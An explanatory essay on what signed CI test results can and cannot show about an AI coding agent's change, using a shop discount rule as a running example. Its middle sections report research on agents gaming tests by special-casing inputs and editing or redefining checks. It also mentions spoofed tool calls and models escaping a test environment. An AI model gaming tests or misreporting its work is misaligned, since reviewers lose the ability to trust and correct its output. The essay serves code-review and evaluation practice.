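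Half of those 22 patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. One was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly rejected ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library then accepted points with imaginary coordinates as well as ordinary ones. A test that only repeats the reported problem can't expose this kind of fault.

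*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 accepted attempts by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent split the task description into requirements and looked for any that the attempt might violate. It then wrote tests that the developers' solution had to pass and the attempt had to fail. A second agent rejected tests of anything the description didn't ask for. This addresses the problem that left 51 of the PatchDiff cases undecided, because merely differing from the developers' solution no longer counts against an attempt.

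| Benchmark | Where its tests come from | Accepted attempts | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers' pull requests | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | Automatic checkers written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Developers' commits, with human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written by hand for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | Several layers of hidden checks | 28 | 53.6% |
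| All five | | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the wrong attempts. Without it, the share falls to 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. DeepSWE did surprisingly badly, given that its makers specifically set out to avoid weak tests. Its tasks are long, and a longer task probably has more requirements for the tests to miss.

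In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to let programmers assign new values to list items at regular intervals, including in reverse order. The benchmark's tests always took the new values from a separate list, so they missed a fault in one accepted patch. The patch copied values one at a time into the original list, which gives the wrong result when someone assigns a list to itself in reverse. With 1, 2, 3 the result should be 3, 2, 1, but the first copy overwrites the 3 before the program has read it, and the result is 1, 2, 1.

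These rates come from the judgement of language models, and it is often unclear whether an attempt violated a requirement or the task never stated that requirement. A reduced version of the audit examined a few attempts per task and ran the tests it found on all the other attempts at that task. Yao and colleagues tried this version on three benchmarks, where it rejected 63.6% of accepted attempts. The full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections, and Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. The full audit could also have missed faults, since it stopped after three rounds of writing tests. Its main advantage over an opinion is that anyone can rerun each test and see the attempt fail.

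In the cheaper version, an AI agent wrote tests from the task description, the existing tests and the developers' solution, before seeing any attempt. These tests found only 13.4% of the wrong attempts that the full audit had identified. Adding tests written after looking at particular attempts raised this to 72.4%. For the shop, this suggests that a reviewer will find more by reading the agent's condition and asking where it could go wrong than by asking for more tests in general.

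None of these percentages gives the chance that the shop's change is wrong. The benchmark's tests came from people who knew the right solution, and the agent could neither see nor edit them. The shop's agent could see and edit its tests, so its passing result is weaker evidence. But the benchmarks accept a patch without anyone reading it, and a reviewer who reads the code may notice faults that the tests miss.

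### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (out of 500) that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the audited tasks, they found flaws in the tests or the description serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a capable programmer.

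In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced particular details of the implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that was not in the description. For one SymPy task, the developers' original change had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

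The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them, so unfair tests would be more likely among them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid, and says the figure depends on how strictly one judges them.

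OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026), a review had found roughly 30% of its tasks broken, with some too strict, too vague or misleading. Yao and colleagues report a similar figure of 29.2% for the same benchmark, but theirs is the share of accepted attempts that were wrong. Weak tests overstate agents' ability and over-strict tests understate it, and a benchmark or even a single task can have both problems.

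When all the tests pass, the main danger for a reviewer is that some of them accept wrong code, because an over-strict test can't make a faulty program pass. Over-strict tests matter more when the result is a failure. For example, if one of the shop's tests required the discount function to have a particular internal name, a correct change could fail that test, and the agent would have good reason to edit it.

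Passing an over-strict test can also be a warning sign. One SWE-bench task required an `edit_only` parameter that its description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the project the task came from. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model's training data had included information about the change. When code matches a detail that nobody requested, the reviewer should ask where the agent got it.

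## Whether the tests check the behaviour that was requested

A customer of the shop orders €95 of goods and pays €10 for shipping. The agent's code compares the total of €105 with the €100 threshold and takes €9.50 off. The owner asked for a threshold of €100 of goods, excluding shipping, so this customer should have paid the full price. The tests miss the error because every test of the discount uses the helper `order`, which sets shipping to zero. The price of the goods then equals the total, so the tests give the same result whichever one the code compares with €100.

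A test with paid shipping would help only if its expected value came from the owner's rule. Suppose the agent had read the request as "€100 including shipping" and then tested its work thoroughly. It corrects the comparison to `total >= 100` and writes these four tests:

| Order | Discount the agent's test expects | Discount the owner asked for |
|---|---|---|
| €100 of goods, free shipping | €10 | €10 |
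| €99.99 of goods, free shipping | None | None |
| €95 of goods, €5 shipping | €9.50 | None |
| €95 of goods, €4.99 shipping | None | None |

This suite is good by the standards of the previous section because it runs every line, checks the threshold to the cent and would kill every mutant discussed there. However, it would also kill a mutant that leaves shipping out of the total, even though the owner wanted the program to work that way.

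The suite satisfies premise 5 when measured against the agent's rule, and its mutation score could be 100%. But the tests still don't check the requested behaviour, so premise 6 is false.

### Where the right answers come from

Every test needs a source for its expected value. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys decades of research on the oracle problem, which it defines as the challenge of telling a program's desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong.

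Formally, they treat a test oracle *D* as a function that takes a record of what a tester did and what the program returned, and either accepts or rejects it. The function is partial, so it may give no answer for some records. They also imagine a "ground truth" oracle *G* that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if it accepts only what *G* accepts, and complete if it accepts everything *G* accepts:

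- Soundness: *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)
- Completeness: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

The third test in the table is neither sound nor complete. It accepts a discount of €9.50 on €95 of goods, which *G* rejects, and it rejects a discount of zero, which *G* accepts. According to Barr and colleagues, nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases. A tool can calculate coverage and mutation scores without *G*, so neither measure detects the misreading.

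The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317 publications, uses a formal specification, but the shop has only a sentence in ordinary language. Another 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. The earlier version of the shop's program can be used to check that vouchers still work, but it has the old threshold, so it can't provide the correct result for the behaviour the owner wants to change. A further 76 rely on obvious faults such as crashes, but a wrong discount doesn't cause a crash. The remaining 56 deal with how to cope without an automatic oracle.

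Metamorphic testing, one of the derived methods, would help here. It checks a known relationship between several outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right value of any single one. Under the owner's rule, changing only the shipping charge must never change the discount. A test could compare the discount on €95 of goods with free shipping and with €10 shipping. The agent's code returns discounts of zero and €9.50, so the test fails. But somebody has to derive that relationship from the words "excluding shipping", and an agent that overlooked those words wouldn't write the test. Barr and colleagues conclude that when no other method is adequate, the final source of oracle information is a person.

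### Code and tests by the same author

When one agent writes both a program and its tests from the same misunderstanding, the program passes the tests but doesn't do what was requested. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, meaning that two things made from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. It can happen without any attempt to cheat.

Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent forms its own reading of the request. If it sees the first agent's code, explanation or tests, it may adopt the same misreading. Two agents built on the same model also share training data and tendencies, so separate conversations may not be enough to make their readings independent. Sion and April treat this as an open empirical question.

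Some evidence suggests that shared misreadings are common. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes its own tests and revises its work based on the results. In most of its failures, the finished code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's own tests, which the researchers had held back. The paper attributes this partly to the model's understanding of the task, since further revision against the same tests can't reveal behaviour they leave out.

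*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured such suites more directly. It had four models write tests from a specification alone, then ran each suite on a correct human-written program and, where available, on incorrect programs the same model had written for the same request.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
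|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Both percentages matter, because a suite that fails every program would catch every wrong one. Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rarely rejected the model's own mistakes, as one would expect if the code and tests shared an error. That rejection rate comes from only seven projects, though, and its 95% interval is 1% to 29%. Suites can also reject a correct program for reasons other than a misread request, such as failing to run or being too strict.

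Using the program for real work can expose requirements that both the code and the tests miss. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a new version of `make`, a utility that builds programs from their source files. All the agents' tests passed, yet at first the new version could build little more than a simple C program. Attempts to build real software exposed missing features that took about another week to fix. When the documentation was ambiguous, the study's human operator could run the original `make` on the same input and see the right answer, an advantage the shop's reviewer doesn't have.

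Tests may also check the right rule in the wrong place. The shop's tests call `discount` directly, but if the checkout page used an older copy of the function, customers would see no change. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3% of the failed runs it examined, the agent had either skipped the relevant check of what the user does or checked a helper or stand-in instead. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's test while the live service behaved as before.

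A reviewer can look for a misreading by asking the agent what the requirement is. *SWE-Clar* (2026) asked agents about individual client requirements and separately tested their code for each one. When an agent answered correctly, its code passed 86.3% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. When it answered incorrectly, the code still passed 33.9% to 68.4% of the time. A wrong answer is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Even when the client had fully explained initially hidden requirements, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of them. For the shop, a reviewer can quickly ask "Does shipping count towards the €100?" before reading any code.

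### Code written to fit the tests

Suppose the reviewer notices the shipping error and adds a test with €95 of goods and €10 shipping, expecting no discount. The agent could respond with one new line:

```js
function discount({ goods, shipping }) {
  if (goods === 95 && shipping === 10) return 0;
  const total = goods + shipping;
  // the rest as before
}
```

This is special-casing, which means writing code for the particular inputs in the tests instead of the general requirement. The new test has the right expected value and passes, but a customer with €96 of goods and €10 shipping still gets a discount.

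*ImpossibleBench* introduced the method that researchers now use to measure whether agents pass tests by departing from the specification. It alters the visible tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version makes a single expected value wrong. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain integers, and the altered test requires 3 where the correct count is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct check and adds another with a different expected value for the same input. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so an agent that passes must have departed from it.

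In the 2025 experiments, models passed the tests in four ways: editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, returning different results on repeated calls, and special-casing the specific inputs tested. On the one-off tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but left special-casing possible. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

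In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) repeated the experiment with three current Claude models on short, single-function tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every pass was on a one-off task, so Sonnet passed 39 of its 90 one-off tasks (43%). No model passed a conflicting task, because a single special case can't return two different values for one input. All the passes came from special-casing, through an added branch, an early return or a rule changed to fit the wrong value. None of the final files contained an edited test.

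Sonnet passed 29 of the 30 original tasks, so it could usually do the work honestly. Ghosh also ran hidden checks on a copy of each finished solution, in a fresh container that the agent never saw. The hidden checks were the tasks' original tests, which agree with the specification. Any solution that passes an impossible task must fail them, so in this experiment they confirm the result but don't measure how well hidden checks detect cheating in general.

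If such a run had taken place in a CI system that signs its results, every field in the attestation could have been true. The test file would have had the expected digest, the stated command would have run on the stated commit, and the job would have written "PASSED" because every test passed. Running the tests again would give the same result, and comparing them with the approved tests would show no changes. Premises 1 to 4 would all hold, even though the code was written to return a wrong answer and the tests passed because of that wrong answer.

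Like the earlier *ImpossibleBench* figures, these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the tests were deliberately wrong. *Truthgate* is also a preprint from one small laboratory, Cygnux Labs, and covers only one company's models. Ghosh didn't run Opus on the original tasks, so there is no honest pass rate to compare with its low rate. The experiment does show that current models sometimes special-case when they can see a test they can't otherwise pass.

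For the shop, the remedy is to check the owner's rule on orders the agent hasn't seen, such as €96 of goods with €8 shipping. *ImpossibleBench* found that hiding tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. A project can let the agent see and run most tests and keep a few back for the review.

### Passing tests and merge decisions

In the experiments so far, somebody knew the right answer in advance. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with the broader standard of whether a project would accept the change.

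METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests from the projects' own solutions in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed those tests, and found none ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. Only one of the four failed to implement the core functionality correctly. The researchers roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four acceptable.

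Four pull requests from an old model are a very small sample. In METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The study covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

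The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a change: it didn't correctly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the first is directly about premise 6. A maintainer who rejects verbose code may agree that it did what the issue asked, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing changes failed to meet the request. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the merged human solutions, which shows that they are an inconsistent oracle.

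The maintainers found some changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. The conditions didn't completely favour either side, since agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, while the maintainers had no CI tools and agreed to overlook missing tests. Newer models may do better.

### Linking the request to the commit

The shop's attestation contains no reference to the request. A project could add the issue's address and a digest of its text, in case the owner later edits the issue. If the project also keeps a copy of the text, an auditor can confirm that the words "excluding shipping" were there when the agent began.

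The digest of the request covers only the text that somebody chose to include, so it leaves out a clarification made in a later comment or a phone call. If a step of the CI job supplies the digest, the job wrote that claim too, and an agent that can edit the workflow could link its commit to a different issue. The link is stronger if the owner or the issue tracker signs the request before the agent starts. Even then, the signatures establish only which text someone linked to which commit. The digest would still match if the agent replaced every test with one that always passes.

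Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record of the agent's work that includes such a link. Their predicate has an optional list of requirements, where each entry gives an issue's address and, optionally, its title. In their example, the entry for the issue "Rate limit POST /api/orders" contains no digest. The prompt is better protected because it is in the log of the agent's session, and the signed statement includes a digest of that log. But the prompt in the example is only a short instruction followed by a ticket number. An auditor could prove which instruction the agent received, but not what the ticket contained that day, unless the log also recorded the agent reading it. The format also has a place for other inputs, with an optional digest, and a project could store the full issue text there.

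Their system passes these records to a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules to structured data. By comparing existing fields, the engine can check whether the record names an owner, whether the model is on an approved list and whether a person reviewed the change. Kainan and Hershman say that whether a code change matches a requirement written in prose "sits outside that deterministic check". The engine can't check whether the tests match the requirement either. The digests of the request and the test file are unrelated strings, and comparing them cannot show that €95 of goods with €10 shipping should get no discount.

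### A second model as judge

Another language model could read the request and judge whether the change matches it. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a model evaluates the session logs against policies written in ordinary language, and the system signs the verdicts and the evaluator's version as "alignment evidence". Their example reports "ALIGNED" for a policy on mandatory context and two sets of guidelines, but has no verdict for the ticket. A project could add a policy about the ticket, but the signed verdict might still be wrong.

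*The Verification Horizon* measured the accuracy of a similar judge. The Qwen Team built an agent that reads a task's instruction, explores the project, runs commands and decides whether the tests match the instruction. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often a judge's positive verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The judge scored 91 to 95 on whether an instruction was clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched it, because it also had to work out from the source code what the tests covered. It scored best when it could see the developers' real solution, which a reviewer of a new change doesn't have.

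Model judges also miss more cheating in larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reported that they caught 86% to 89% of it on short programming tasks, but only 42% to 65% on tasks from real software projects. Newer judges may do better on both.

A judge with these error rates can still be useful if its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of requests, and the judge flags 80% of the misreadings and 10% of the correct changes. When the judge reports a match, the chance of a misreading falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and flags only 40% of the misreadings, the chance falls only to 6.9%. A judge therefore has the same problem that Sion and April raise about a second test-writing agent. If the shop's judge first reads the agent's summary, "lowered the threshold to an order total of €100", it may check the code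 against the summary instead of the owner's sentence.

It is better to ask the judge for an order on which the program's discount differs from the one the request implies. It might answer with €95 of goods and €10 shipping, where the program takes €9.50 off and the request implies no discount. Anyone can run that order to see what the program does, so only the expected value is a matter of opinion, and the owner can settle that in seconds. Finding no such order is weaker evidence, since the judge may have looked in the wrong places.

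Sometimes the request doesn't specify the correct behaviour. If a customer buys €110 of goods with a €20 voucher, the owner's sentence doesn't settle whether the order reaches €100. *The Verification Horizon* observes that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out. A judge that must return "match" or "no match" has to guess in such a case. If it may also list unclear orders, it can leave the decision to the owner.

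The owner's answers can then become part of the request, as a short table of orders and discounts in a file that the agent can't edit. The tests take their expected values from that table, and a verifier can use the table's digest to confirm that the tests ran against the version the owner approved. Whether the tests match the request is now a matter of interpretation only for orders that aren't in the table. However, the agent could special-case the listed orders if it can see them.

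## What a reviewer may claim from a verified green result

The shop's attestation has a valid signature and a "PASSED" result. The reviewer now has to comment on the pull request, and others will rely on that comment, such as the colleague who merges the change or an auditor who reads it next year. If the comment were just "Tests verified, looks good", they couldn't tell which of the six premises the reviewer had checked.

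### Wording for each claim

In this table, "verification" means the full series of comparisons: the signature, the certificate, the signer's identity, the subject's digest and the predicate type.

| Group | Condition to check | Wording for the review | Next evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from verification alone | None | "The shop's test workflow signed this statement, and nobody has altered it since." | The workflow file, at the version in the certificate |
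| Follows from verification alone | None | "The statement is about commit `4c1e9a70` and reports that its tests passed." | Which commit the job fetched, and which program wrote the result |
| Follows if a condition holds | Trusted result writer: a program beyond the reach of the agent's code compared the outputs and wrote the result for this commit | "The 214 listed tests passed on this commit." | A statement for every attempt |
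| Follows if a condition holds | Pinned workflow: the certificate contains the digest of the approved reusable workflow, which starts Jest itself | "The approved workflow started the tests with the approved settings." | The digests of the container image and the lock file |
| Follows if a condition holds | Complete record: the reviewer has a statement for every attempt, and the project has turned off retries within a run | "The tests passed on the first attempt." | A few reruns on another machine |
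| Follows if a condition holds | Compared test files: the reviewer has compared the tests and support files with the main version | "The agent changed one test, the threshold test, and I have read the edit." | Tests at any value the edited test no longer checks |
| Follows if a condition holds | Reviewer's tests: the reviewer took the expected values from the request | "The discount is right at €100 and €99.99 with free shipping." | Orders with paid shipping |
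| Follows if a condition holds | Held-back tests: the agent never saw these orders | "The discount is also right for eight orders the agent hadn't seen." | The owner's answer for any order the request leaves unclear |
| Never follows from the attestation | No condition supports "The code has no faults" | "These tests found no fault. I haven't checked what they would miss." | Surviving mutants in the changed lines |
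| Never follows from the attestation | No condition supports "The change does what was asked" | "The tests pass. I haven't compared their expected values with the request." | The owner's own list of orders and discounts |
| Never follows from the attestation | No condition supports "The agent solved the general problem" | "The code passes the tests the agent could see." | Tests the reviewer wrote and held back |

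The conditions in the middle group can't replace one another. Comparing the test files doesn't help much if the agent's code could have rewritten the result, and a trusted result writer will also record a pass from weakened tests.

The organisations behind these tools set similar limits. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope. GitHub warns that an attestation doesn't guarantee security, and leaves users to define their own policy and judge the software against it. The wording in the last group therefore describes the evidence instead of the code, so a claim such as "these tests found no fault" stays true even if someone later finds one.

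### The discount change, line by line

Both claims that verification alone supports are true of the agent's faulty change. The workflow signed the statement, and the statement records a pass for the right commit. A reviewer who checked nothing else would approve a program that gives no discount at exactly €100 and counts shipping towards the threshold.

The line about compared test files leads a reviewer to the threshold fault. The comparison shows that the edited test no longer checks the threshold closely, so the reviewer can then ask for a test near €100. An order of exactly €100 exposes the fault.

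The line about the reviewer's own tests leads the reviewer to the shipping fault, because the next evidence it lists is an order with paid shipping. The reviewer could also find this fault by comparing the tests' expected values with the words "excluding shipping". If the agent responds by adding a special case for that one order, a held-back order of €96 with €8 shipping will expose it.

The lines about the result writer, the workflow and the attempts would not have exposed either fault, because the tests did run and pass. Those checks guard against other problems, such as a falsified report or a voucher that loads too late in most runs.

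The reviewer's comment could read:

> The shop's test workflow reports that 214 tests passed on `4c1e9a70`. The agent edited the threshold test, which no longer checks orders near €100. I tried two orders. €100 of goods with free shipping got no discount but should have got €10 off. €95 of goods with €10 shipping got €9.50 off but should have got no discount. Please fix the rule and leave my tests as they are.

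### How much confidence a green result adds

A green result is still evidence that a change is correct, and its strength depends on how often wrong changes also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the agent's changes are correct, and that correct changes pass the tests 95% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, 700 are correct and 665 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 120 of those pass. Correct changes therefore account for 665 of the 785 green results, so a green result raises the reviewer's confidence in a change from 70% to 84.7%.

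This is Bayes' rule. If *c* is the share of changes that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct change passes and *w* the chance that a wrong one passes, then:

P(correct | green) = *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*w*)

A green result multiplies the odds that the change is correct by *s*/*w*, which here is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If the tests passed every change, the ratio would be 1 and confidence would stay at 70%.

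Suppose that a fraction *m* of red results reach the reviewer as green. The chance that a correct change appears green becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*, and the chance for a wrong change becomes *w* + (1 − *w*)*m*. If *m* is one in five, these chances are 96% and 52%, and confidence that a change is correct after a green result is 81.2%. The table compares this with truthful reports and with better tests.

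| | Wrong changes pass 40% of the time | Wrong changes pass 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One in five red results reported as green | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| Truthful reports | 84.7% | 95.7% |

A project that starts with weak tests and some false reports gains 3.5 percentage points by making its reports truthful and 7.7 points by improving its tests. Doing both adds 14.5 points, more than the two separate gains combined, because better tests fail on more wrong changes and truthful reports ensure that the reviewer sees those failures.

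With these numbers, the ranking of the two improvements reverses when more than about 34% of red results appear as green. If half of them do, better tests alone give 80.5%, while truthful reports alone still give 84.7%. The ranking also depends on how much the tests can improve. If the project could lower the pass rate of wrong changes only from 40% to 30%, truthful reports would be the better choice once more than about 15% of red results appeared as green.

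Rerunning the same 214 tests adds almost no confidence if the fault is consistent, because a wrong change that passed once will pass again. A test the agent hasn't seen can add more. If all correct changes pass such a test, and half of the wrong changes that got through the original tests fail it, then a pass raises confidence that the change is correct from 84.7% to 91.7%.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) provide a real counterpart to these numbers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They studied agents' patches to Django that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests, derived from the developers' fixes, reject 16.7% of such patches, which leaves 83.3% correct by that standard. The researchers then had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 patches at three effort settings. The models could read the issue and the project's code, and could write and run their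 own tests.

Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 94% of the correct patches and 47% of the wrong ones. If 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 90.9% of the patches it accepts would be correct, compared with 91.2% at high effort. If half the incoming patches were wrong, only 66.6% of those accepted at medium effort would be correct. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. At low effort, 18 of Opus's 90 reviews had no recorded reasoning, and Opus accepted the patch in all 18, including six wrong patches.

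The true error rates may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the labels judged that the issue didn't require the behavior that the failing test checked, so some acceptances counted as wrong may have been right. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose product puts an AI review before every push, but their results don't support relying on such a review alone.

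### Trust in green checks and badges

Even a reviewer who knows the formula may give a green mark too much weight, especially when tired. The evidence on whether reviewers do this is mixed.

In surveys, reviewers say they are cautious about code from agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 239 practitioners how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed CI. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept a change written by a person and 19.7% one written by an AI. The survey may overstate the gap, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to report on the same respondents. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human-written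 changes and 23.8% for AI-written ones. Only 15.0% said that, when checking complicated logic, they trust AI output if the tests pass.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 61.5% of participants were likely to accept AI-written test additions that had passed CI without asking for an explanation. But a new test that passes shows only that the test agrees with the program. Reviewers may therefore be least careful with test files, which determine what later green results mean.

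People's behaviour may also differ from their survey answers. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about automated checks. The study compared reviewers' comments on test files before and after six large open-source projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. In Pandas and Spark, reviewers commented on fewer test files right after adoption, and in Spark the decline continued. In three other projects, the typical rate of commenting on test files was at or near zero both before and after. Across all six, the study found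 no statistically significant shift in attention from tests to program code. A shift appeared only when the researchers excluded VSCode, where reviewers had hardly ever commented on tests.

Sun and colleagues warn team leads not to let test code become "trusted by default" once the checks pass. Their data are consistent with that concern but don't prove it, because reviewers can read a test carefully without commenting. The projects may also have used other automated checks before the adoption date.

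Older studies give mixed evidence on how CI affects code review. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found more review participation after builds that passed, possibly because reviewers feel more confident about starting on code that works. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) describes an earlier study of 685 projects in which CI reduced review comments by about one per pull request. CI may have already caught a problem, or reviewers may have looked less closely. A developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) described a simple policy: "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge."

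Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for people's changes. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer's review counts as independent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found oversight weakening as reviewers got used to agents, but none of these findings isolates the effect of a green mark.

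There is even less evidence about signature badges. GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on correctly signed commits (*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, 2025). The badge depends on the signature, so it would appear on the agent's faulty commit if somebody had signed it correctly. A hurried reviewer could easily read "Verified" as a judgement of the code, but none of the studies above tests whether reviewers do.

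Making checks easier may help more than warning people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which people engaged more with a task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. The shop's review page could show the edited lines of the threshold test beside the green mark and include a box where the reviewer can enter an order and see its discount. The reviewer could then try €95 of goods with €10 shipping in a few seconds.

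### Whether signing test runs is worthwhile

GitHub advises against attesting frequent builds made only for automated testing, and that advice is sound for a small team. The shop's reviewer can see the result in the test run on GitHub's website, and in a public repository each signature leaves a permanent entry in a public log. The shop would probably gain more from spending an afternoon writing tests for amounts around €100.

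*S3C Update GitHub* (Skogman and Heidinger, 2025), a set of slides by GitHub staff about the signing feature, includes the point "Signed != secure", where `!=` means "does not equal". The slides also report that customers find it hard to decide what to verify and where in the development process to enforce it. A project that starts signing before making those decisions will collect attestations that nobody uses.

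The case for signing is stronger when an agent reports its own success. If the reviewer has only the agent's statement in its summary that all tests pass, nothing limits how often that statement is false. Kainan and Hershman discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The incident was extreme and is weak evidence about ordinary coding work, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it ran.

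When a workflow that the agent can't edit signs the test result, a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. But signing doesn't correct a false result that the agent's code wrote inside the job. In the example with one false report in five, suppose half of the false reports arise inside the job and half afterwards. Signing would prevent only the later ones, so confidence would rise from 81.2% to 82.9%, rather than to the 84.7% possible if all of them were prevented. To prevent the others, the project has to separate the tested code from the program that writes the result.

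Signing also matters when a program makes the decision, particularly if it runs outside GitHub. The shop's release system could infer that every commit on the main version has passed its tests because GitHub's settings require it, but SLSA advises against such inferences, since access settings are almost impossible to get right and keep right. An administrator might turn off the requirement for an urgent fix and forget to restore it. If the release system required an attestation for each commit, it would detect a missing one. It could also confirm that the code going live is the code the team tested, a use SLSA suggests for companies' internal work.

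Records can also help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in a GitHub workflow at Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, and stole a token for publishing its Python package. According to Skogman and Heidinger, the attestation and its log entry were very useful in the investigation, and the attackers' second release had no build provenance. This example concerns build records, and GitHub has an interest in telling it. A signed test result could similarly show which commits went through the normal process and which bypassed it.

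The shop could start signing when somebody marks a pull request ready to merge, and then sign every attempt on that commit, including failures. The agent's earlier pushes would go unsigned, but the record for that commit would still show any failed runs that were discarded. If no program or auditor will ever verify these records, the shop should follow GitHub's advice and leave test runs unsigned.

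### When a gate keeps only the word "passed"

An automated gate often reads an attestation and reports only a single word. Kainan and Hershman propose that gates refuse any change whose record is missing or fails verification, which is a good minimum. But a gate with only that rule and a check for "PASSED" would treat 214 tests passing on the first attempt the same as 190 passing on the third, and nobody could tell the two apart from its output.

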